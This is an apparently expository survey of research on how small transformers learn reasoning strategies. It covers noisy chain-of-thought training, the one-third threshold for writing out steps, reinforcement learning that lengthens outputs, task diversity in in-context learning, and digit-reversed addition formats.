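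Lowering the modulus to 83 and adding brackets to the question, as in (2 × 9) − 19, had very little effect. Both variants are too close to the original experiment to test other kinds of reasoning, since all the chains still have a single intermediate step and use modular arithmetic.

### Longer problems

Longer problems make it harder for a model to do without its written steps. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million weights from scratch on artificial school word problems that took up to 15 operations to solve, all modulo 23. In one version of the training data, they kept each correct final answer but replaced every worked solution with the solution to a different problem, so the written steps contained no information about the question.

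| Training data | Accuracy on all problems up to 15 operations | Accuracy at 15 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 100% | 99% |
| No written solution | 88% | 25% |
| Solutions to other problems | 82% | 20% |

On the longest problems, the models without useful steps scored little better than the 15% or so that a model would get by always answering 0. On problems of up to four operations, however, the models trained on the wrong solutions were right almost every time. They must have computed these answers from the question, since the training solutions could not have led to them. This is skip-step reasoning at 100% step noise, and it works only on problems the network can solve without the help of written steps.

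Puduppully and colleagues also shuffled the words in only the first part of each solution. Shuffling the first 10% of the sentences did not measurably reduce accuracy, although the models no longer wrote any valid solutions. With 30% shuffled, accuracy at 15 operations fell to 75%, still far above the 25% of a model that writes no solution. So the models could benefit from a partly unreadable solution. But the researchers did not edit the models' solutions to test which parts the answers depended on, so these results can't show where a model would switch from following its steps to ignoring them.

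Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, altered the written steps directly, using existing language models instead of training new ones. The models tracked four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps and wrote down the arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. Of the Qwen3 models tested, the smallest (0.6 billion weights) gave the answer that followed from the altered step in 16–18% of cases, and the largest (14 billion) did so in 97–100%.

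This only appears to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that a deeper network starts to skip its steps sooner, because the tasks differ in whether skipping is possible. None of the models that Xin tested could solve problems with four or more swaps without writing the steps, so a larger model could not work out the answer internally but was better at continuing from what it had written. Wang and colleagues' chains are short enough for three layers to solve internally, and extra depth makes that easier.

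On two-swap problems, the largest Qwen3 model answered correctly without written steps 58% of the time, compared with 9% for the smallest model given the same kind of training. Xin combines problems of different lengths in the headline figures. Reporting the two-swap problems separately would show whether larger models begin to ignore the written step once they can solve the problem without it.

Training on noisy steps need not change a model's behaviour permanently. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a language model with a billion weights on corrupted solutions, some of which ended in the right answer, and found that later reinforcement learning restored its accuracy. They measured only accuracy, so we don't know whether the model went back to using its steps or found another way to the answer.

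## Share of worked solutions: answering at once or writing out the steps

In the noise experiments, every training example contained an intermediate step, so the models always wrote one. When only some examples contain steps, a model also has to learn whether to write them. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studied this with transformers of two to eight layers. If fewer than about a third of the training examples contained the steps, the model's most probable output was an answer without steps, which was no more accurate than a guess. Above that share, the model wrote out every step and got the answer right.

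### Guessing and counting

The task was to compute the *parity* of a string of zeros and ones, that is, whether it contains an odd number of ones. The string 101101 has four ones, so the answer is 0, for even. Changing any one of the six bits changes the answer, so knowing only five of them gives no information about it. A network that hasn't yet combined all the bits therefore does no better than chance, and training gets very little signal about how to improve it.

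Keeping a running parity is much easier. Going through 101101 from left to right gives

1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0,

and the last number is the answer. Each number depends only on the previous one and the next bit. If those two are equal the result is 0, and otherwise it is 1. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much lower upper limit on the error for parity with steps than without them, although a high upper limit doesn't prove that the error is large.

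Even a shallow transformer can represent parity, by averaging the bits with attention and converting the average into odd or even, so the network's size is not the obstacle. With 11 or 12 bits, some of Tsilivis's models eventually learned to answer at once, but with 12 bits only one of three seeds did so within 100,000 steps. That model may have memorized the answers instead of learning to count, since there are only 4,096 strings of 12 bits and it was trained on each of them thousands of times.

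A different training schedule can make the direct answer easier to learn. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trains a model to compute the parity of the bits at 16 secret positions in a 30-bit string. Training starts with written steps and gradually replaces them with blanks, so the model has to compute more of the steps internally.

### A mixture of short and long examples

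Tsilivis and colleagues mixed two kinds of training example. A short one gives only the answer, and a long one gives the whole running parity:

101101 → 0

101101 → 1 1 0 1 1 0

Let q be the share of long examples. The main experiments used 50-bit strings, with 256 new examples at each of 50,000 training steps, or 12.8 million in total. There are about 10¹⁵ such strings, so probably none appeared twice in a model's training.

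The results depend on how one reads the model's output. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable next token, while *sampling* draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Under sampling, the trained models wrote long outputs with probability q, the same share as in their training data. The long outputs were correct and the short ones were right half the time, so overall accuracy was

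q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2.

Accuracy is 62.5% at q = 0.25 and 87.5% at q = 0.75. It rises linearly with q, with no threshold.

Under greedy decoding, the accuracies at those two shares were about 50% and 100%. Tsilivis and colleagues located the switch near q = 1/3 by training models on 25-bit strings with closely spaced shares, including 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 and 0.35. Their grid was much finer than the one Wang and colleagues used for step noise. But each point is the median of only three runs, and greedy results were unstable close to the threshold.

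### Why the switch comes at one third

The model switches to writing out the steps before long examples become the majority. If 300 of 1,000 training examples are long, those 300 outputs all start with the first bit of the string, because the running parity of a single bit is the bit itself. The other 700 outputs start with the answer, which the model can't predict and which equals the first bit by chance in about 350 cases. The first bit is therefore the most probable first token, with about 650 cases out of 1,000, and greedy decoding selects it.

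The model then has to stop or continue. Of those 650 examples, 350 stop and 300 continue, so greedy decoding stops and the model's answer is just a copy of the first bit.

With 350 long examples, there are 650 short ones, and about 325 of these start with the first bit. Now 350 examples continue and 325 stop, so greedy decoding continues and writes the complete running parity. In general, it continues if

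q > (1 − q)/2, or q > 1/3.

The examples that answer at once are split between two answers, and the model can't predict which one is correct. A worked solution therefore only has to be more probable than each of those answers separately, so it can be the most probable output even when the two answers together are more probable.

The probability of continuing after the first bit is 2q/(1 + q), which is 46% at q = 0.30 and 52% at q = 0.35. Greedy decoding turns this six-point difference into a switch from never continuing to always continuing. The *temperature* controls a range of settings between sampling and greedy decoding. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how lowering the temperature raises the larger probabilities and reduces the smaller ones, so that sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero. At a temperature of 0.1,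 the same two models would continue 18% and 68% of the time.

The switch can therefore be made sharper or more gradual after training, without changing any weights. Models on either side of the threshold have learned nearly the same thing, and both can write a correct solution, but they differ in which output comes first.

*Learning through Internalization* (2026) separates the two more directly. In one experiment, the training data mixes solutions of different lengths and includes a token that specifies the length. By changing that token, the experimenter can make the same trained model answer at once or write more steps.

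### How the format moves the threshold

The threshold of one third is specific to this format. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained a model with 124 million weights to multiply numbers, the threshold was close to one half. They don't explain the difference, but the format suggests a reason. In the multiplication task, short outputs all start with the same marker, while long ones start with the working. The model's guesses for short outputs are therefore no longer divided at the first token, so long outputs must make up more than half of the training examples to become the more likely choice.

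Partial solutions can also move the threshold. In one experiment, 10% of the examples had every step, 35% left out about half of the steps, and 55% had only the answer. The model learned to solve the task under greedy decoding by writing medium-length outputs, although far fewer than a third of the examples were complete solutions. The same count explains why, since 350 of every 1,000 examples are medium-length, while only about 275 are short ones that start with the first bit and then stop.

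Errors in the training data matter more if they affect every step. When only the final answer is sometimes wrong, the threshold stays at one third, because the model has already decided whether to continue by then. If each step is wrong 10% of the time, the same count puts the threshold at about 38%. The errors also accumulate. If η is the error rate per step and d the number of bits, sampled accuracy is

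(1 + (1 − 2η)ᵈq)/2.

With 50 bits, η = 0.1 and q = 0.25, this is less than a thousandth of a percentage point above guessing, so a model with almost no measurable success may still have learned each step well.

### How rewards lengthen the output

Below the threshold, a model can write correct solutions but rarely does. Tsilivis and colleagues found that *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on its own outputs according to a reward, quickly makes correct solutions more common. STaR, the simplest of their three methods, samples outputs from the model, keeps the correct ones, trains the model on them and repeats.

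Suppose 5% of the outputs are long. Out of 1,000 samples, 50 are long and all of them are right. The other 950 are short, and about 475 of them are right by luck. The next round trains on the 525 correct outputs, of which 50, or 9.5%, are long. If the model again matches the proportions in its training data, the share of long outputs after each round is

q(next) = q / (q + (1 − q)/2) = 2q/(1 + q).

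Each round doubles the odds of a long output against a short one, because long outputs are right twice as often.

| Round | Long outputs | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 54.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 58.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 64.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 45.7% | 72.9% | 100% |
| 5 | 62.7% | 81.4% | 100% |

These figures are calculated from the formula. Sampled accuracy improves in every round, while greedy accuracy stays at chance for three rounds and then jumps to 100%. At q = 0.25, one round is enough to pass the threshold.

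In the experiments with 50 bits and q = 0.25, greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% almost immediately, and output length grew from 1 to 50. The other two methods, REINFORCE and GRPO, gave similar results, although they update the model by a different rule and need not follow this recurrence exactly. Most runs succeeded even when the reward checked only the final answer. The main exception was STaR at high temperatures, where this reward made training unstable.

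Reinforcement learning works here because the model has already learned the long solutions. When only 5% of the examples were long, reinforcement learning did not work reliably if it began after 20,000 steps of ordinary training, but it was more likely to succeed if it began after 50,000. In some runs that started too early, the outputs became longer without becoming reliably correct, so longer outputs alone do not show that a model has learned the method. Tsilivis and colleagues did not alter the written steps to test whether the answer depended on them.

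The point at which reinforcement learning begins can also determine which solutions it favours. In an experiment with 15 bits, 10% of the examples were long and 10% were medium-length. After 5,000 steps, the model had learned only the long solutions, and reinforcement learning made it write those almost exclusively. After 50,000 steps, it had learned both kinds, and it used both after reinforcement learning. With a penalty on length, training from the 50,000-step model produced an accurate model that wrote less, but training from the 5,000-step model failed.

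*RL Excursions during Pre-training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues) applied reinforcement learning to intermediate versions of a language model trained from scratch. Reinforcement learning was effective on versions from very early in training, and on harder problems the choice of training data mattered more than model size. This fits the parity results, where the starting point must contain some solutions for rewards to make more common.

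### What the theorem proves

Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of these results for a much simpler model, a series of linear predictors, one for each output position. Each predictor after the first can use the input bits, the tokens written so far and the products of the latest token with the input bits. If we write the bits as 1 and −1, their parity is their product, so the correct next step is always one of the quantities the predictor can use.

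After ordinary training, this model writes long outputs with probability close to q, and greedy decoding fails below one third. The theorem then covers STaR with a reward that checks every written step. The number of rounds needed to reach perfect greedy accuracy grows at most in proportion to

log((1 − q)/q).

The total number of training steps grows as a fixed power of d, as long as q is at least about 1/dᵏ for some constant k. With k = 2 and 50 bits, one long example in 2,500 would meet this condition, and the recurrence would pass one third after 11 rounds. A share that halved with each additional bit would shrink too fast to meet it. The guarantee covers only how the number of steps grows with d. It doesn't show how long a real run takes, since the detailed bounds contain terms as large as d⁹.

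Each round in the proof starts with a new model, so only the previous model's correct outputs carry over. This shows that the changing mixture of data is enough to cause the switch. But the first predictor can only add up weighted bits, so it can't represent parity however long it trains. The theorem therefore guarantees that the direct answer fails, whereas the transformers failed at it because they had too little training. A separate lemma extends the one-third threshold to any model that can use every combination of bits except the one containing all of them. This reasonably describes a transformer that hasn't yet learned parity.

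For some tasks, a transformer may be unable to answer correctly at once, even with unlimited training. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task where the model must follow a chain of links to its end. For infinitely many chain lengths, a transformer of fixed depth that writes no steps must get at least one input wrong. This result doesn't show how often it would fail in practice.

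### When rewards favour short answers

The doubling in the parity experiments comes from a particular pair of success rates, 100% for long outputs and 50% for short ones. More generally, each round of STaR multiplies the odds of a long output by

(success rate of long outputs) / (success rate of short outputs).

In multiplication, a short guess is almost never right, so a single round would remove nearly all the short outputs. With GRPO, models trained on 10% or 25% long examples went from almost 0% to 100% greedy accuracy in many settings. The exception was seven-digit multiplication with 10% long examples, where none of the three seeds had learned the long solutions before GRPO.

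Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, with worked solutions in only 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning then lengthened its answers and quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model trained on complete solutions. At the start of reinforcement learning, nearly all of its 32 attempts at one problem were short. The only correct attempt had "could not solve the problem" in place of the reasoning, yet it earned the highest reward. Short guesses can therefore earn rewards in language models too, though less often than on the parity task.

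This experiment is weaker evidence for the mechanism because Llama had already been trained on other mathematics. Two of the starting points led to accurate models even without worked solutions in the fine-tuning data, and those models' answers did not get longer.

If short outputs are right more often, the same formula predicts that answers will get shorter. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports that Gemma's answers grew longer during reinforcement learning because longer ones succeeded more often, while Qwen Math models showed the opposite trend. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that models may shorten their reasoning if longer reasoning gets lower rewards at the start. That early disadvantage could disappear once the model gets better at long solutions, but by then training may already have made them rare.

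## Number of different tasks: recalling known tasks or inferring the rule from examples

In most of the experiments so far, each model had one rule to learn and could store it in its weights. A model trained on a mix of many unlabeled rules has to infer from the prompt which one applies.

*In-context learning* is learning a task from worked examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. A model can do this by recalling the training task that best matches the examples and applying it, or by inferring the rule from the examples alone. Either strategy works on familiar tasks, but only inferring the rule works reliably on new ones. Which strategy a model learns depends largely on *task diversity*, the number of different tasks in its training data.

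### A rule the model has never met

Suppose every task has the form z = ax + by modulo 29, each with its own hidden pair (a, b). The prompt gives two examples:

x = 1, y = 2, z = 21

x = 3, y = 1, z = 23

The question is x = 4, y = 3, and the hidden pair is (5, 8), which never occurred in training. The correct answer is 5 × 4 + 8 × 3 = 44, or 15 modulo 29.

A model that recalls tasks has no training task that fits both examples. It may have trained on (7, 7), which fits the first example, and (6, 5), which fits the second, but these give the wrong answers 20 and 10 to the question. A model that infers the rule can use the fact that (4, 3) is the sum of (1, 2) and (3, 1). Because the rule is linear, the model can add the two given answers without working out a and b. This gives 21 + 23 = 44, which is again 15 modulo 29.

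In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with two, four and six layers on tasks of this kind. There are 841 possible pairs (a, b) modulo 29. Each prompt contained up to 32 examples, and the researchers held some tasks and some inputs (x, y) out of training. All the models in the table solve known tasks on familiar inputs, but they differ in what else they can do.

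| Phase | Known task, new inputs | New task, familiar inputs | New task, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorisation | no | no | no |
| In-distribution generalisation | yes | no | no |
| Out-of-distribution memorisation | no | yes | no |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | yes | yes | yes |

Training on more inputs per task helped the models with new inputs, as in the original grokking experiments. Success on new tasks depended mainly on the number of training tasks. Six-layer models solved new tasks if they had trained on at least 256 tasks, about 30% of those possible. Their accuracy on the training tasks fell at the same time. He, Doshi and colleagues conclude that a model trained on few tasks matches the prompt to one of them, but has to work out the rule when there are too many tasks to store.

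The figure of 256 applies to a training scheme in which the researchers chose the tasks in groups of four according to a fixed pattern and gave every task an equal share of each batch. When they drew the batches at random, the models learned none of the tasks.

### Two ways to infer the rule

The models that solved new tasks used two methods. *Ratio matching* works if the question is a multiple of one of the examples. For instance, (2, 4) is twice (1, 2), so its answer is 2 × 21 = 42, or 13 modulo 29. *Modular regression* combines several examples, as in the sum above.

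The four-layer models used ratio matching when the prompt had few examples, but with about ten they switched to modular regression and solved new tasks almost perfectly. The two-layer models, the shallowest that could solve new tasks, stayed with ratio matching and did worse. Inputs modulo 29 have 30 possible ratios, so with ratio matching, ten random examples cover about 29% of questions, and even 31 cover only about 65%. Modular regression needs just two examples with different ratios.

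The models also differed internally. Every number from 1 to 28 is a power of 27 modulo 29, so a network can multiply two of these numbers by adding their exponents, which is equivalent to rotating around a circle of 28 steps. In the models that solved new tasks, some attention heads arranged the input pairs in such circles, and the circles themselves formed a circle. This pattern deteriorated in models trained on fewer tasks, which is evidence that those models used a different mechanism and were not only less accurate.

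Deeper models could lose the ability to solve new tasks as training continued. In the six-layer model with 256 training tasks, accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell, a pattern known as *transient generalisation*. The researchers' map of the phases uses early stopping, so 256 is the number of tasks at which the ability appears at some point in training, though it may not last. With 256 tasks, the four-layer model still solved some new tasks at the end of training, while the two-layer model failed on them.

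### A threshold in linear regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, had already found a similar change with continuous numbers. Each of their tasks is a hidden list of eight weights, w. An example consists of eight input numbers, x, and an answer

y = w·x + noise,

where w·x means multiplying each weight by its input and adding up the results. The noise has a variance of σ² = 0.25, and each prompt holds up to 16 examples. The best way to estimate w depends on which tasks can occur.

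If only the M training tasks can occur, the best estimate is a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

The sum over j measures how badly task i fits the examples, so tasks that fit well get most of the weight. If any list of weights can occur, with each weight drawn from a normal distribution, the best estimate is *ridge regression*:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

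Here X is the table of example inputs, y the list of their answers, and I the identity matrix. The training tasks don't appear in this formula.

For example, suppose each task has a single weight, which is 0.5 in one training task, 2 in the other, and 1.2 in the new task. The prompt gives the examples (1, 1.3) and (2, 2.3). Recall averages the two training weights, counting 0.5 for 89% and 2 for 11%, and estimates 0.66. Ridge regression estimates 5.9/5.25 = 1.12. With more examples, ridge regression approaches 1.2, while recall approaches 0.5, the training weight nearest to 1.2.

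Up to about 64 tasks, the main transformer, which had eight layers, performed like the recall formula. With more tasks, its performance moved smoothly towards ridge regression, with no jump at the *task-diversity threshold*. Raventós and colleagues defined this threshold by what happens when the model gets more training data on the same set of tasks. Below the threshold, more data moved the model's predictions towards recall, as one would expect because recall has the lowest possible training loss. Above it, more data moved them towards ridge regression. The threshold lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768).

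Raventós and colleagues infer from this reversal that the smooth change would steepen with more data and become a true phase transition with unlimited data per task. This is an extrapolation, since their largest batches were only four times the size of the smallest.

A model above the threshold might still be recalling its training tasks, but imprecisely. Researchers tested this by replacing each stored task in the recall formula with a small cloud of similar tasks, choosing the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this formula, so imprecise storage alone doesn't explain its success.

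The threshold depends on weight decay, unlike the critical dataset size within one task, as Varma and colleagues describe it. Stronger weight decay consistently lowered the number of tasks needed, but it also made the models' predictions worse. For a smaller four-layer model, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

### Competing methods

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, tracked the change during training and as the number of tasks varied. Their tasks are Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, and each chain has its own table of probabilities for moving between ten symbols. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by between 4 and 2,048 different chains.

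To predict the next symbol, a model can recall the training chains that fit the sequence or estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. Either way, it can count single symbols or pairs of neighbouring symbols, which makes four methods. Shuffling a sequence destroys the pairs but doesn't change the counts of single symbols, so it can be used to test which counts a model uses. To detect recall, Park and colleagues gave a model sequences from a new chain and tested whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains.

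After 839 training steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as the number of training chains increased, then dropped abruptly at 64 chains. At medium diversity, the models also changed method during training, from recall to inference and then slowly back to recall. With 128 chains, for example, the error dropped on all chains after about 600 steps, but later rose again on new chains only.

Park and colleagues explain this as a competition between recall and inference. Recall predicts the training chains better, so it gradually takes over even if inference has formed first. To check this, they described each model's predictions as a weighted average of the four methods and fitted the weights using training chains alone. The fitted weights then predicted when the model would get better or worse on new chains. In one run, the training loss fell smoothly while the model's mix of methods changed.

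The outcome also depends on how easily the model can store the tasks. When Park and colleagues made the model's vectors four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many chains before it inferred probabilities from pairs. With two symbols instead of ten, the chains were so simple that the model almost never used this method, even with 2,048 of them.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traced the circuits behind the methods in a similar two-layer model. Inference from pairs uses an *induction head*, an attention pattern that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads off what came next. Recall from pairs uses a different circuit, which combines evidence from the whole sequence into a vector that represents the chain. Attention measurements changed along with the predictions, so these phases differ in mechanism as well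 as behaviour.

### Fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula for when one method should overtake another, which the competition account doesn't predict. The formula assumes that training favours methods that fit the data well, but also has the simplicity bias Wang and colleagues proposed. Recall fits the training tasks better, while inference is simpler because it doesn't have to store them.

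The balance between the two is

η = γN^(1 − α)ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β),

where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower the loss of recall is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of recall and inference. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated them by compressing the code and data that each method needs and measuring the size of the result. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained models. The share of recall in a model's predictions is then

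1/(1 + e^(−η)).

Early in training N is small, so complexity matters most and inference is ahead. Recall fits the data better, and this advantage grows with training. But K_M increases with the number of tasks, so recall takes longer to catch up when there are more tasks.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a fairly sudden change. Suppose the fit term is 0.1 × √N and the complexity term is 10. After 6,400 steps, η = −2 and recall's share is 12%. Its share is 50% after 10,000 steps and 88% after 14,400. Adding enough new tasks to double the complexity term, with the fit term unchanged, moves the halfway point from 10,000 steps to 40,000.

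Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, a classification task and an urn task, in which the model estimates the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. They mapped how close each model's predictions were to recall or inference for different numbers of tasks and training steps. The predicted share of recall correlated with these measurements at 0.98 or 0.99 in all three settings, although they had not fitted the formula to the maps, so the predicted boundary was almost exactly where they observed it. The formula also predicted the models' individual outputs well, explaining an average of 97% of the variation in regression.

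Predicting the exact boundary is harder than achieving a high correlation over a whole map, because one method clearly dominates in most of the map. The constants also depend on the task and the network, so researchers have to train and measure some models before they can use the formula to predict the boundary for others. For example, the fitted constant β fell as the feed-forward layers became wider, meaning that wider networks tolerated more complexity and memorised more. This agrees with Park's result for wider models.

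### How sharp the threshold is

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute part of what Raventós and colleagues concluded. In the urn experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, even models trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards recall. If there were a fixed threshold, these models should have moved towards inference. The time until recall takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, so with enough tasks, a training run of fixed length will end before the switch. The threshold would then depend on when training stops.

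The best evidence against this is that Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller models for four times as long and found the same threshold. But four times as long may be too short if the waiting time grows steeply enough. Wurgaft and colleagues also accept that inference could last indefinitely when there are so many tasks that both methods give nearly the same predictions.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured when a model was halfway back to recall. Another measurement was of when the turn back begins, which is when the model agrees most closely with ridge regression. In the regression models below the threshold, that moment came only about 39% later for each doubling of the number of tasks. The two results seem to conflict, but both could hold if the turn takes much longer to complete with more tasks.

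Gibson and colleagues propose that there are two thresholds. Below the lower one, the recall circuit forms before inference from pairs can develop. Above it, inference forms first, after a time that doesn't depend on the number of chains, K. Recall still replaces it later unless K is also above the upper threshold, K₂*. Between the two thresholds, inference lasts for a time that grows roughly as

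1/(K₂* − K)²,

so halving the distance to K₂* makes it last about four times as long. Above K₂*, Gibson and colleagues expect inference to last indefinitely, because the network can no longer reliably store and retrieve any of the chains. No finite run can confirm this directly, but the steep growth in the waiting time and the failure of storage both support it.

They also found that the change from counting single symbols to counting pairs is abrupt in models that infer the rule, but gradual in models that recall known tasks.

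A theoretical paper, *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), derives a threshold from the amount of data each strategy needs. Each task is a topic that generates documents. Learning the topics themselves takes more data as their number grows, but learning the general method doesn't. Above a certain number of topics, the model learns the general method first. This method stays stable for longer when there are more topics, but the specialised solution eventually replaces it.

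Some published boundaries depend partly on how they are defined. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) places the boundary between memorisation and generalisation where the test loss is six times the training loss. It describes this as a rough estimate, and a different ratio would move the boundary.

Some models can use both strategies, so "switch" may also be too strong a word for them. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on tasks such as predicting the rolls of biased dice. For familiar dice, a model combined internal vectors representing the dice it had trained on. For new dice, the same model could often use statistics from the prompt, which it represented in a nearly separate set of internal dimensions. Those dimensions appeared only when the training data contained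 enough different tasks, and models that had them still used recall for familiar tasks.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), in-context learning appeared and then gave way to a hybrid strategy that uses both the prompt and information stored in the weights. The two strategies shared parts of their circuits, so the growth of one could speed up the growth of the other.

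### Wrong labels that leave the method unchanged

Wrong answers in the training data do not always change the strategy a transformer learns. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to sort points into three classes using up to 64 labelled examples in the prompt, with a different classification rule for each prompt. They extracted an approximate version of the models' method, then found the same method when each label had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random wrong one.

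If X holds the positions of the example points and Y their labels, each layer first computes how much attention the points pay to one another:

A = softmax(αXXᵀ + γYYᵀ).

The softmax turns each point's scores into weights that add up to one, with more weight on points that have similar positions or labels. The layer then updates both tables:

X → X + α′AX and Y → Y + γ′AY.

Each point moves in the direction of a weighted average of similar points, so the classes move apart. The unlabelled test point moves with the examples it most resembles and gets their label.

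Averaging makes this method tolerant of errors. Of 20 points that belong to one class, about 14 keep the correct label, and each of the two wrong labels goes to about three. The correct label still dominates the average, and the errors partly cancel out.

Two things limit what the experiment shows. Lutz and colleagues made the weights readable by randomly reordering the input coordinates and class labels inside every layer during training. This favours weights of the extracted form whatever the task, which partly explains why that form appears again under noise. "The same method" also means the same equations with different constants, and those constants determine how much the model relies on positions and how much on labels.

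The networks also had no feed-forward layers. Every prompt had a new rule and new errors, so storing a wrong label would not have helped with the next prompt. In the label-noise experiments with modular addition, by contrast, the same wrong answers recurred throughout training, so a network could lower its loss by storing them.

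## Multi-digit addition: how formatting and the number of examples change what is learned

Training examples for ordinary addition can be written in several ways, even though the rule to be learned is the same. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained models to add numbers of up to three digits. With answers written in the usual way, accuracy levelled off below 90%. With the digits of the answer reversed, models went from being unable to add to adding almost perfectly as the number of training examples increased over a narrow range.

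### Four ways to write a sum

The standard model has six layers and 10.6 million weights, and it reads each digit as a separate token. A training set of 10,000 examples contains all 100 sums of one-digit numbers, 900 sums with two-digit numbers and 9,000 with three-digit numbers. Lee and colleagues balanced the number of carries because random sampling produces too few sums with zero or three carries. They tested the models on sums that were not in the training set.

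| Format | Output for 128 + 367 | Examples needed | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | about 87% accuracy at 10,000 | 13 |
| Reversed | 594 | jump between 1,000 and 4,000 | 15 |
| Short worked solution | digit and carry for each column, then 495 | 2,000 | 64 |
| Detailed worked solution | every step of the column method, then 495 | 1,000 | 281 |

The paper puts the jump for the reversed format at about 2,500 examples, but elsewhere it says this format needs more than twice as many examples as the short worked solution to reach 100%. The worked solutions need fewer examples, but each one is much longer. A thousand detailed solutions contain 281,000 tokens, while 4,000 reversed sums contain 60,000.

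The comparison between the plain and reversed formats is not entirely fair, because each reversed example starts and ends with a dollar sign and the plain ones do not. Adding the dollar signs to 10,000 plain examples raised accuracy from 88.2% to 97.8%, so most of the gap at that size came from the dollar signs, not the digit order. The reversed format was still more accurate and needed fewer examples.

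### Why it helps to write the last digit first

To compute 128 + 367 = 495 from left to right, a model has to write the 4 first. This is 1 + 3, but only if the tens column doesn't produce a carry. The tens are 2 + 6, plus the 1 carried from 8 + 7 = 15, which makes 9, so there is no carry. Changing the last digit of an input by one can change the first digit of the answer, since 132 + 367 = 499 but 133 + 367 = 500. Lee and colleagues prove that any method that writes the highest digit first needs access to all the input digits from the start.

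To add 128 and 367 in reversed order, the model first writes 5 for 8 + 7 and carries 1. It then writes 9 for 2 + 6 + 1, and finally 4 for 1 + 3. Each step uses two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, however long the numbers are. This fits the results for sums of up to five, seven and ten digits, where the plain format needed more examples as the numbers got longer, while the other formats needed roughly as many examples at each length.

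The reversed answer doesn't show the carries, but a model can work them out from the column it has just finished. If the two input digits add up to more than the digit it wrote, there was a carry. In the example, 8 + 7 is more than 5, so the model carries 1, while 2 + 6 is less than 9, so it carries nothing. The worked solutions show each carry, which may be one reason models trained on them need fewer examples.

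Lee and colleagues also tested what the models rely on. They replaced the first two digits of an answer with random wrong ones and let the model write the third. In the reversed format, the third digit was right 81% of the time and never off by more than one, as one would expect from a model that adds the column correctly but sometimes gets the carry wrong. In the plain format, the third digit was right only 50% of the time. In a three-digit answer this is the units digit, which depends on just two input digits and no carry, so a model that added by columns would still have got it right. When only the second digit was wrong, and only by one, the plain-format model got the third digit right 99.85% of the time.

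These tests use answers unlike any in the training data, but they are good evidence that the two formats lead to different strategies. The reversed model mostly adds column by column, while the plain model depends in a more complicated way on the digits it has already generated.

### Filling in an addition table

To explain the sudden jump, Lee and colleagues compare learning addition to *matrix completion*, the problem of filling in a table when only some of its entries are known. This is possible if the table has a low *rank*. A table has rank 1 if each entry is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column, and rank 2 if it takes two such tables added together to produce it. The addition table has rank 2, because

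i + j = i × 1 + 1 × j.

Here is a small part of it, with five of the nine entries filled in:

| | 7 | 18 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 27 | 38 | ? |
| **35** | ? | 53 | 75 |
| **61** | ? | ? | 101 |

Suppose we don't know how to add and treat the row and column numbers only as labels, but know that any two rows differ by the same amount in every column. In the column for 18, the second row is 15 higher than the first. The missing entry in the second row is therefore 27 + 15 = 42, and the one in the first row is 75 − 15 = 60. In the last column, the third row is 26 higher than the second, so the third row's missing entries are 42 + 26 = 68 and 53 + 26 = 79.

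This works because the known entries link all the rows and columns. Without the 53, nothing would connect the first row with the other two, and none of the gaps could be filled.

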